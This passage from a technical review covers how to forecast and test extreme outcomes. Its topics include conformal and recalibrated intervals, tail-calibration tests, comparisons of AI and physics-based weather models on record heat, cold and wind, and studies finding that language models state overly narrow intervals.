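With a target miss rate of 10% and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers the rate used to set the next interval by 0.45 percentage points, which widens that interval, and a hit raises the rate by 0.05. These changes cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss. If the rate starts at the target and the target is below one half, the average miss rate after N outcomes differs from the target by at most (1 − target + step)/(N × step), without any assumption about the data. This bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 after 10,000, although convergence is usually faster.

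In the tail, this guarantee is nearly useless. With a target of 0.1% and the same step, one miss pushes the rate from 0.1% to −0.4%, and a negative rate means an infinite interval. Each hit then raises the rate by only 0.0005 percentage points, so the intervals stay infinite for about 800 days. Infinite intervals can't miss, so they bring the long-run average back to the target, but they are useless as limits. A step ten times smaller avoids these infinite intervals, but the bound would then take two million days to come within 0.1 percentage points of the target.

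At less extreme levels, the method can work well. Cuonzo and Deliu updated each tail separately on simulated series with skewed noise and strong dependence over time. Coverage was close to 95% in each tail, whereas the standard adaptive intervals missed almost entirely on one side. On three US exchange-traded funds, they combined several step sizes according to past performance. Separate updates again brought the lower limit's coverage close to its 90% target, while a standard volatility model and two-sided conformal intervals covered too little.

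### Recalibrating epidemic forecasts

Flu forecasters often publish a whole distribution instead of one interval, and their past errors can be used to correct all of it at once. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, look up the probability that each past forecast assigned to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecasts were calibrated, these probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only 88% of them are at or below 0.95, the method relabels the forecaster's 95% quantile as the 88% quantile.

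They tested this on 27 forecasting models from a US flu forecasting network, over nine seasons. A model's errors change during an epidemic. For example, some models predict too little growth before the peak and too little decline after it. The correction for a given week therefore used forecasts made within three weeks of the same date in other seasons. It combined the original forecast with two estimates of the error pattern, one taken directly from past outcomes and one using a smooth beta curve.

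For flu levels one to four weeks ahead, 25 of the 27 models became almost perfectly calibrated. Forecast scores improved on average by about as much as they would from forecasting one week less far ahead. Forecasts of a season's onset and peak were harder to correct, and only about three quarters of the models improved. The corrections for each season could draw on later seasons as well as earlier ones, which a live forecaster can't do. But the beta curve improved the average score with only two other seasons to learn from, or about 150 past forecasts.

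The method is weakest in the tails. Except in special cases, the density of a beta curve is zero or infinite at its ends, so the corrected forecast may give extreme outcomes far too little or far too much probability. Using past outcomes directly doesn't solve the problem, because a few hundred of them contain almost no information about a 1-in-1,000 event.

Recalibration also needs a history of comparable forecasts, and the US flu forecasting challenge had little of it when it switched to predicting hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that the combined forecast's 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes one week ahead and 84% four weeks ahead in the first season. In the second season, they covered 86% and 78%. But intervals can reach their stated coverage. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts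 over winter 2024-25 in England*, 90% intervals often covered close to 90% of outcomes, and those for flu usually covered more.

Coverage dropped in both countries when the epidemic changed course. In England, it fell in mid-November, when flu admissions rose earlier than expected. In the US, only one model, which relied on human judgement, had 95% intervals that covered more than 80% of outcomes as admissions climbed to their peak in the winter of 2022–23.

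## How can forecasts of extremes be tested, and what did tests of AI weather models show?

Two flu seasons were enough to show that some 95% intervals covered only about 80% of outcomes. Limits further into the tail take much longer to test, because even a bad one rarely fails. A 99.9% limit should miss one outcome in 1,000 on average. If the true miss rate is four times that, an alarm set at four or more misses in 1,000 outcomes will detect the problem only about 57% of the time. Lowering the threshold to three misses raises the detection rate to 76%, but also raises the chance of a false alarm from 2% to 8%.

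### Counting misses

Banks have this problem when they check value at risk. The economist Paul Kupiec published the standard test in 1995. It compares the number of misses with the number that the nominal level implies. With x misses in n outcomes and a nominal miss rate of α, the test statistic is:

2 × [x × ln(x / (nα)) + (n − x) × ln((n − x) / (n(1 − α)))]

The statistic is zero when the observed miss rate equals α, and it increases with the difference between them. If the true miss rate is α and the sample is large, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a tester who accepts that rate of false alarms rejects the limit when the statistic is above 3.84.

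For 1,000 outcomes and a 99.9% limit, the test statistic is 2.6 with three misses and 5.1 with four, so it takes at least four misses to reject the limit. With no misses the statistic is 2.0, so the test can never reject such a limit for being too cautious, even if it is ten times higher than it needs to be.

If a bank's 99% limit is correct, a year of 250 trading days should produce 2.5 misses on average, and the test rejects the limit for under-coverage at seven or more. If the true miss rate is 2%, twice what it should be, the test rejects the limit in only about 24% of years. At the 99.9% level, detecting a doubled miss rate 78% of the time requires 10,000 outcomes, or 27 years of data with one outcome per calendar day.

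The test also assumes that misses are independent, although extremes often cluster. Like value at risk itself, it doesn't account for the size of a miss.

### How often and by how much

A forecaster who reports a whole distribution can be tested on size as well. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, split the question into two parts. The first is whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply:

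occurrence ratio = number of outcomes above the threshold / sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it

A ratio above one means that the forecasts made extremes look too rare. The second part concerns severity. For each outcome above the threshold, one calculates its position within the forecast tail:

position = 1 − (forecast chance of exceeding the outcome / forecast chance of exceeding the threshold)

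Suppose a forecast gave a 2% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 0.5% chance of more than 16 mm, and 16 mm fell. The position of that amount within the forecast distribution above 10 mm is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If the forecasts are right about severity, the positions from many such events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the forecasts underestimated how large the extremes would be.

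Forecasts are tail calibrated if the ratio approaches one and the positions approach an even spread as the threshold rises toward the highest possible outcome. In practice, a tester has to stop at a threshold that enough outcomes have exceeded.

Correct coverage at every level does not guarantee this. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half the time the forecaster predicts an even spread from −1 to 1, and half the time an even spread from 0 to 2. The first forecast's 90% upper limit is 0.8, which 20% of outcomes exceed, and the second's is 1.8, which none exceed. Average coverage is therefore 90%, and the errors also cancel at every other level. But the true chance of an outcome above 0.9 is 10%, while the two forecasts give it 5% and 55%, an average of 30%. For outcomes above 0.99, the average forecast chance is about 25 times the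 true chance.

The occurrence ratio can also look right when the forecast severity is wrong. Suppose half of all days are calm, with exponentially distributed gusts averaging 1 unit, and half are stormy, with exponentially distributed gusts averaging 5. A forecaster knows this but labels each day calm or stormy at random, with equal probability. The average forecast chance of exceeding any threshold then matches the actual frequency. But nearly all gusts above 20 units occur on stormy days, and the forecaster has labelled half of those days calm. As a result, about 37% of these gusts fall in the top tenth of the forecast distribution above 20 units, where only 10% should.

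Allen and colleagues applied both checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected a physics-based model's forecasts using either a logistic distribution or a generalized extreme value distribution. The logistic version was about 1% more accurate by a standard score, but its tail was much too light. The extreme value version was much better calibrated in the tail, although it did not pass every formal test. At 15 mm, roughly the 99.5% quantile, it passed the severity test, but its occurrence ratio was borderline (p = 0.04). Those tests treat the forecasts as independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring stations on the same day.

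### Why scoring only the extremes rewards exaggeration

A tempting way to compare forecasters is to pick out the days when an extreme occurred and see whose forecasts came closest. Suppose the record for a town is 40 °C. On each of many similar days, the temperature will reach 41 °C with a probability of 10% and 35 °C otherwise, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. The single number with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 35.6 °C. A second forecaster predicts 41 °C every day:

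| Forecast | Average squared error, all days | Average squared error, record days only |
|---|---|---|
| 35.6 °C | 3.2 | 29.2 |
| 41 °C | 32.4 | 0 |

On record days alone, the ideal forecast of the mean looks terrible and the exaggerated one looks perfect. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

The distortion grows as the selected days become more extreme. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a given state of knowledge, raising the cut-off can never reduce the apparent shortfall of an ideal mean forecast. If the temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the ideal forecast is 38 °C. That forecast is too low by an average of 3.1 °C on days above 40 °C, 4.7 °C on days above 42 °C, and 6.6 °C on days above 44 °C. Someone who plotted these errors might well conclude that the forecaster could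 not predict high temperatures.

Threshold-weighted scores avoid the problem. They fix the threshold in advance and score every day, but count only the part of the forecast above the threshold. With F(z) for the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z, the most common version is:

score = ∫ [F(z) − H(z)]² dz, from the threshold upward

Here H(z) is 1 if the actual outcome was at or below z, and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. In the example with a 40 °C record, only the range between 40 and 41 °C affects the score. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has F(z) = 0.9 there, and scores 0.01 on an ordinary day and 0.81 on a record day, for an average of 0.09. The forecaster who is certain of 41 °C scores 1 on an ordinary day and 0 on a record day, for an average of 0.9, so the exaggerated forecast is now ten times worse instead of perfect.

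This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the true distribution. The Brier score, also proper, applies to a single event such as "a new record". It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

However, proper scores can't replace checks of tail calibration. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that for any proper scoring rule, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible one. Allen and colleagues showed that using several scores together doesn't solve this problem.

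### Training for the tail

If errors in the tail barely change an ordinary score, training a model on that score does little to correct them. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tested adding a second term to the training loss, either the threshold-weighted score or a direct measure of tail miscalibration. The models forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations, with a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5% quantile.

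They tested a simple linear model, a neural network that predicts the centre and width of a fixed type of distribution, and a generative network that can produce any shape. The table gives the change relative to the same model without the extra term, with plus signs for improvements:

| Model | Added to the loss | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail miscalibration | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
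| Linear | Weighted score | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail miscalibration | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Weighted score | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail miscalibration | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
| Generative network | Weighted score | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

The linear model's overall miscalibration was small to begin with, so the 187% increase was smaller in absolute terms than the improvement in its tail. The weighted score still looks like the better choice, since it improved tail calibration by almost half in all three models with little loss of calibration elsewhere.

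Wessel and colleagues also trained each type of network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random elements of training. Without an extra term, the 100 networks had nearly identical accuracy and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. Choosing a network by its average score would therefore have meant choosing its tail almost at random. Both extra terms made the networks' tails much more alike. There were too few data to test higher thresholds, so it is unknown whether this would work for much rarer winds.

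### Single-valued AI forecasts of records

Conventional weather models solve equations of atmospheric physics. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes, and produce forecasts far faster. They have matched or beaten the leading conventional models on many standard measures, but it was unclear whether they could forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data.

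In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four are deterministic, meaning they give one value for each place and time instead of a range of possibilities.

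The records came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For each land grid cell and calendar month, Zhang and colleagues took the most extreme value between 1979 and 2017 as the record. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. There were far fewer separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

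The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all cases, but HRES was more accurate on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast fewer records than occurred, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and expected probabilistic AI models to face similar difficulties.

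The growing errors are weak evidence of a cap, because an ideal forecast of the mean would show the same pattern. Developers usually train deterministic AI models to minimize squared error or something close to it, so the output approximates the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so its forecasts don't shrink toward the mean.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran two checks that account for false alarms. In one, they selected cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. In the other, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down to compare how many real records the models caught at the same rate of false alarms. HRES did better in both.

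Zhang is also a co-author of a later paper that examines how much the choice of score matters. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a newer AI model, Aurora, on records in 2022. Unlike the main comparison in the earlier paper, this one judged every model against the same data. Over lead times from one to ten days, the forecasts of heat and wind records compared with reality as follows:

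| Model | Heat records forecast per record observed | Heat records missed | False share of heat record forecasts | Wind records forecast per record observed | Wind records missed | False share of wind record forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.52 | 47% | 65% | 0.99 | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 0.60 | 70% | 50% | 0.27 | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.37 | 82% | 50% | 0.18 | 96% | 76% |
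| Aurora | 0.38 | 73% | 29% | 0.15 | 90% | 36% |

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, HRES generally performed best, as in the earlier paper. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error on all cases, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. Scoring only observed records ignores false alarms, while the threshold-weighted error penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. A city that would rather issue ten needless heat warnings than miss one heatwave might reasonably prefer HRES.

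Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how informative and how well calibrated the forecasts were. The four models' forecasts were about equally informative about records, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so, and the large differences in score came from calibration. So the AI models' forecasts often rose when a record was likely, but not far enough to cross the old record.

### AI ensembles and heat records

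An ensemble is a set of forecasts, typically about 50, that represent different ways the weather could develop. The share of forecasts above the old record gives the probability of a new one. An ensemble can therefore give a new record a 20% chance even if its average is well below the old record, so it tests extrapolation more fairly than a single value does.

Two papers from October 2026 compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of heat up to five days ahead, using Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of Google's GenCast model. Like Zhang and colleagues, they used 1979–2017 as the reference period for records. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction,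 since weather services rarely use raw model output.

In forecasts of heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the raw physics-based ensemble's, WeatherGen's was 21% better, and the corrected physics-based ensemble's was 14% better. The AI ensembles were also better calibrated in the tail. The occurrence ratio for records was 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and about 0.95 for WeatherGen, so both gave records slightly too much probability. The ratio was 1.48 for the raw physics-based ensemble, which gave records too little probability, and 0.72 for the corrected one, which gave them too much.

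Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. This comparison includes only records that occurred, so a forecast can again do well by exaggerating extremes. The corrected physics-based ensemble did as well as WeatherNext 2 here, even though it forecast records too often. The Brier scores are better evidence because they also include days without records.

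Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts of heat, cold and wind two to ten days ahead, on a coarser grid. They compared WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, with a physics-based ensemble, using records from 1979 to 2021. At two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat records and 34% to 41% better for cold records. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

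Van Velthoven and colleagues also moved the threshold beyond the old record, in steps based on how much the monthly extremes vary from year to year. For heat, the AI models' advantage grew beyond the record, whereas it should have disappeared if their forecasts were capped near past extremes. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI ensembles scored 55% to 62% better at two days ahead and 26% to 46% better at ten.

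This result is less impressive than it looks, partly because only 28 cases of such extreme heat occurred, and those in neighbouring cells may have been part of the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also forecast such heat 8.3 times as often as it happened, so the AI ensembles gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, three of the four AI ensembles had worse threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based one. For cold, all four did better than the physics-based ensemble on the extreme cases that occurred.

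Some of the AI ensembles still gave extreme heat too little probability. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen gave heat two standard deviations beyond the record only 64% of the total probability that would have matched the observed frequency, and WeatherNext 2 gave it 68%. U-Cast and GenCast-mini gave it more than twice the matching amount. A badly calibrated ensemble can still beat a worse one by a wide margin.

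The results for wind were weaker. At two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles scored 16% to 19% better than the physics-based one on wind records, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. At ten days ahead, for winds far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast scored about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen still scored better. WeatherNext 2 forecast such winds 5.3 times as often as they occurred.

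### Which data count as the truth?

Thermometers don't cover the Earth in a grid, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction such as ERA5 or with the analysis that ECMWF uses as the starting point for HRES. These two differ a great deal on extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the ECMWF analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

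Van Velthoven and colleagues showed how much this matters by returning to the deterministic models and the year 2020. They selected the records in ERA5 and measured the two-day forecast errors on them twice, once against each dataset. The typical errors (root mean square, in °C for heat and metres per second for wind) were:

| Records | Measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | Fuxi |
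|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | ECMWF analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | ECMWF analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

HRES goes from worst to best between the two heat rows, even though the forecasts and selected records are the same. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of judging HRES against the ECMWF analysis and most AI models against ERA5. When they judged all the models in a comparison against one dataset, they used the ECMWF analysis, which favours HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the check on cases where both models forecast a record. For heat, the AI models did better against ERA5 and HRES did better against the ECMWF analysis. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records against both datasets, although selecting observed records still favours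 it.

The ensemble results also depend on the reference dataset. Wessel and colleagues used the ECMWF analysis, on which WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had done their final training. Against ERA5, both AI ensembles had worse Brier scores for heat records than the physics-based ensemble in three-day forecasts, which were for midnight UTC, but better scores in forecasts for half a day later. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 for their main results. Against the ECMWF analysis, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage on heat just above the record, though they mostly regained it further out.

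Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both datasets make some use of station readings. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with readings from 5,778 stations, using each station's own history to define its records. WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. This is the strongest evidence for the AI ensembles, because it doesn't rely on either disputed dataset for the outcomes. However, about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. This is probably partly because a grid cell averages over an area that can be cooler than the station.

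### What each side has established

Zhang and colleagues showed that deterministic AI forecasts, taken at face value, predict too few records. Biegert and colleagues confirmed this with a different year and a common reference. Anyone who issues a warning only when such a forecast exceeds the old record will miss most of the records. But these results don't show that AI models can't extrapolate, because ideal forecasts of the mean would also predict too few records and would underestimate larger records by more.

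The two ensemble papers showed that AI ensembles gave better probabilities of record heat in 2022 than ECMWF's ensemble did, and station data supported this for two of the AI ensembles. This is hard to reconcile with a general failure beyond past extremes. Zhang's co-author Sebastian Engelke had said in a May press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. That now looks too strong for forecasts of record heat, though it is still defensible for wind, and most AI models still need a physics-based system to supply their starting conditions.

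Neither side has tested extrapolation in the strict sense, because a temperature that breaks London's record may be ordinary in Madrid, and the training data for a global model include Madrid. Wessel and colleagues point to a more direct experiment, in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast them.

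## Do language models state intervals that are wide enough?

An AI weather ensemble gets its probabilities by running many forecasts and counting the outcomes. With a language model, people usually ask for a range directly, such as a 99% interval for next year's sales. No formula connects the stated range to the 99%, so only a test on questions with known answers can show how often such ranges contain the right answer.

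### Ranges that hardly widen

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built such a test, FermiEval, from Science Olympiad questions that need only an order-of-magnitude answer, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (10¹³). They used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing, and asked small, cheap models of that time for intervals at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%.

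The 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average, and coverage hardly rose with the requested level. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, the last column shows what coverage would have been if the model had used a normal distribution with the right centre and a spread 45% too small, which gives the same coverage at the 90% level:

| Requested level | Coverage | Misses, as a multiple of the intended number | Coverage if only the spread were wrong |
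|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 3.7 | 63% |
| 95% | 59% | 8.2 | 71% |
| 99% | 64% | 36 | 84% |

For tail risk, the flatness of coverage across requested levels is a bigger problem than the average shortfall. If a forecaster's spread is only too small, requesting a higher level increases coverage, which is the simple remedy for quantile regression. GPT-4o-mini's coverage stays below 65% at every level in the table. If it were still 64% at a requested 99.9%, outcomes would fall outside the interval 360 times as often as they should, and the requested level would be almost no guide to how rare misses are.

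The misses were probably large, too. At the 99% level, the interval score is the width plus 200 times the distance by which the true answer falls outside the interval, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 238. If most of that came from misses, as seems likely, the true answers that fell outside were on average about three powers of ten beyond the nearest limit.

### A slice of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call the perception tunnel. They hypothesize that what a model has learned supports a full probability distribution for the answer, but the model bases each reply on only one continuous slice of it, as if that slice were the whole distribution. The slice holds a share β of the probability, and its position varies at random from query to query.

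A request for level 1 − α then cuts α/2 off each end of the slice. If a share s of the full distribution lies below the slice, the shares below the two limits are:

lower limit: s + β × α/2

upper limit: s + β × (1 − α/2)

The interval therefore holds β × (1 − α) of the full distribution. (The paper's appendix divides by β here, which must be a mistake, since the result could exceed one.) If the full distribution is correct, the coverage is also β × (1 − α), which approaches β as the requested level approaches 100%. With β = 0.65, the predicted coverage is 58.5%, 62% and 64% at the three levels in the table. These figures are close to GPT-4o-mini's measured coverage, given a standard error of about two percentage points from 500 questions.

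The model may simply give much the same range whatever confidence level the user requests, which would explain the results about as well. Asking for 50% intervals would help distinguish the two explanations. The slice hypothesis predicts that these intervals would contain the true value about 33% of the time, while a fixed range would still contain it more than 60% of the time.

Repeating each question many times would test the hypothesis more directly. Since s is spread evenly between 0 and 1 − β, the position of the lower limit is spread evenly over a stretch of length 1 − β that starts at β × α/2. The α/2 quantile of those positions is:

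β × α/2 + (1 − β) × α/2 = α/2

This is the correct position for the lower limit, whatever the value of β. A user who wanted a 99% interval could therefore collect several hundred replies, then take the 0.5% quantile of the lower limits and the 99.5% quantile of the upper limits. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works under their assumptions but report no experiment.

In this experiment, with β = 0.65, the lower limits should vary between the 0.3% and 35% quantiles of the full distribution. If they barely move, the hypothesis is wrong in this form. If they move but the pooled interval still covers too little, the full distribution is wrong, and asking again can't fix that, just as adding networks to an ensemble can't remove an error they share.

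Researchers may also be able to measure a model's distribution over numerical answers without querying it repeatedly. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) estimates quantiles of that distribution from the model's internal states. Comparing these quantiles with the limits the model states would show whether the stated range leaves out part of the distribution.

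### Token probabilities and conformal adjustment

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single integer, the power of ten, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They then added integers to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reached the requested level.

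Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, so the token probabilities reflected much uncertainty that the stated ranges left out. But coverage still levelled off, and the 99% sets missed 10% of the time, ten times as often as they should. One reason may be that the method uses only about 20 tokens, which cuts off the rest of the tail. The interval score improved at the 95% and 99% levels but got worse at 90%.

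Conformal adjustment, which widens the ranges according to errors on the calibration questions, brought coverage close to the requested level for every model and cut the average interval score at the 99% level by 59%. However, it widens every range by the same number of powers of ten, however hard the question is. At 99.8%, the adjustment depends on the single worst calibration error, and a perfect method would miss only one of the 500 test questions, so success at that level is weak evidence.

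### Newer models

The FermiEval models are now old. Three tests from 2026 asked newer ones for intervals:

- Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, gave 11 models 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from the news, along with a tool for searching about 320,000 earlier articles.
- Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models for 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious.
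- Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, had DeepSeek V4 Pro forecast how planned changes would affect the performance of machine-learning models on 24 tasks.

| Test | Requested level | Coverage | Misses, as a multiple of the intended number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | 80% | 51% | 2.4 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 62% to 79% | 2.1 to 3.9 |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44% | 11 to 18 |

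The clearest sign of progress is in the forecasting test, where intervals from newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models generally contained the true value more often than those from their predecessors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% coverage, but still missed about twice as often as intended. Three models also gave 80%, 90% and 95% intervals on the same questions. They widened their intervals when asked for more coverage, contrary to what the flat FermiEval results might suggest, but their coverage fell further short at higher levels.

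The 21% miss rate at the 90% level can't be compared directly with GPT-4o-mini's 37%, because the questions are so different. Some of the news questions were nearly answered already, such as one about the confirmed death toll of an air crash that had happened months before. Coverage was about 86% when a model finished after one round of searching and 65% when it took five, presumably because the harder questions took longer. Coverage was also much lower for large numbers, with most models below 65% when the true value was above 100,000.

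Coverage for population statistics may be very low partly because of the prompt's wording. The sample prompt asks for a percentage and a "95% confidence interval", which a model could easily interpret as the sampling error of a survey instead of its own uncertainty about the answer. Model size made a large difference, with coverage of 43% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort made no significant difference overall, and *OpenEstimate* (2025) found little effect from effort, prompt or elicitation method in two older models. In the forecasting test, more effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did little for GPT-5.1.

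Hobor and colleagues used a conformal adjustment to bring coverage near 95%, and they say it made the intervals two to five times as wide. Their formula makes them four to ten times as wide, because it adds two to five times the original full width on each side of the estimate. They also recommend at least 15 calibration answers per group, but the adjustment needs at least 19 to give a finite 95% interval.

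Wider intervals don't improve coverage much if the extra width is in the wrong places. When Ning and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a written explanation of why each change should work, its intervals became 21% wider, but coverage was 49%, compared with 51% without the explanation.

### When the model has data to analyse

The most recent models in these tests had to calculate their intervals. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, simulated datasets and the tools to analyse them. In some tasks, the models had to estimate the effect of one variable on another and give a 95% interval. The true effect was known from the simulation.

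The intervals covered too little on both the realistic and the hard version of the exam. In about three quarters of the misses, the estimate was within 25% of the true value, but the interval around it was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate on both versions but came fourth overall on the hard one because of its intervals.

An interval can leave out uncertainty about the choice of method. In one task, the data contained few comparable treated and untreated cases, so the answer depended on how the analyst extrapolated. The true effect was 0.42, and three separate runs of Claude Opus 4.8 estimated it at 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82. An interval calculated within any one of those analyses allows for noise in the data but not for the chance that another reasonable analysis would give a very different answer. Running the model several times would at least have exposed the problem here.

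### Confidence in its own answers

Many applications ask a model how likely its answer is to be right, and the wording of the conversation affects the reply. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers to multiple-choice questions both as the model's own earlier reply and as part of the user's message.

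When the models gave a percentage, their confidence was 18 points higher on average for answers presented as their own. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was equivalent to 27 points. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 11 and 22 points. Flattery would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in what the user says.

A simple remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking about it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this improved calibration but didn't fully solve the problem. Only one of a question's four options can be correct, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Depending on how they measured confidence, the total was between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's. They did not test intervals, so it is unclear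 whether this would widen them.

Much of the overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The average gap between accuracy and confidence, as measured by the probabilities of the answer tokens, was about 6 points before that training and 22 points for the finished assistants.

### Asking for a probability instead of a range

People also state ranges that are too narrow. In one experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for 98% intervals on unfamiliar quantities, and roughly 40% of the true values fell outside them, instead of 2%. Later experiments have repeatedly found the same kind of error. But Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found that people did much better when they judged the probability that an interval they were given contained the answer.

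In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models a question of this second kind. Each model was told a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The true probabilities came from US life tables. On average, the models gave 34% for the 1-year range, where the true probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

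So the models were overconfident about narrow ranges and underconfident about wide ones. They put the chance of an outcome outside the widest range at 19%, more than twice the true 8%. Using that figure to estimate risk would have overstated it, whereas relying on a stated 99% interval will usually understate it. Models widen their ranges too little when the user asks for more certainty, and they raise their stated probabilities too little when the user offers a wider range. People are similarly overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

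Models also differ widely around this average. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave an average probability of 53.5% when the true figure was 54.2%. The other six gave 66.5% when it was 52.8%. In a different test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was so overconfident that it scored far worse than a guesser who always states 25% confidence.

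A more basic limitation of asking for probabilities of rare events is that models often give round numbers. In the life-table test, 91% of the probabilities from the non-reasoning models and 61% of those from the reasoning models were multiples of 5%. Probabilities rounded this way can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000. The test didn't cover risks this small, since even its widest range left an 8% chance of an outcome outside it.

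## Why can a targeted search for rare failures report too low a risk?

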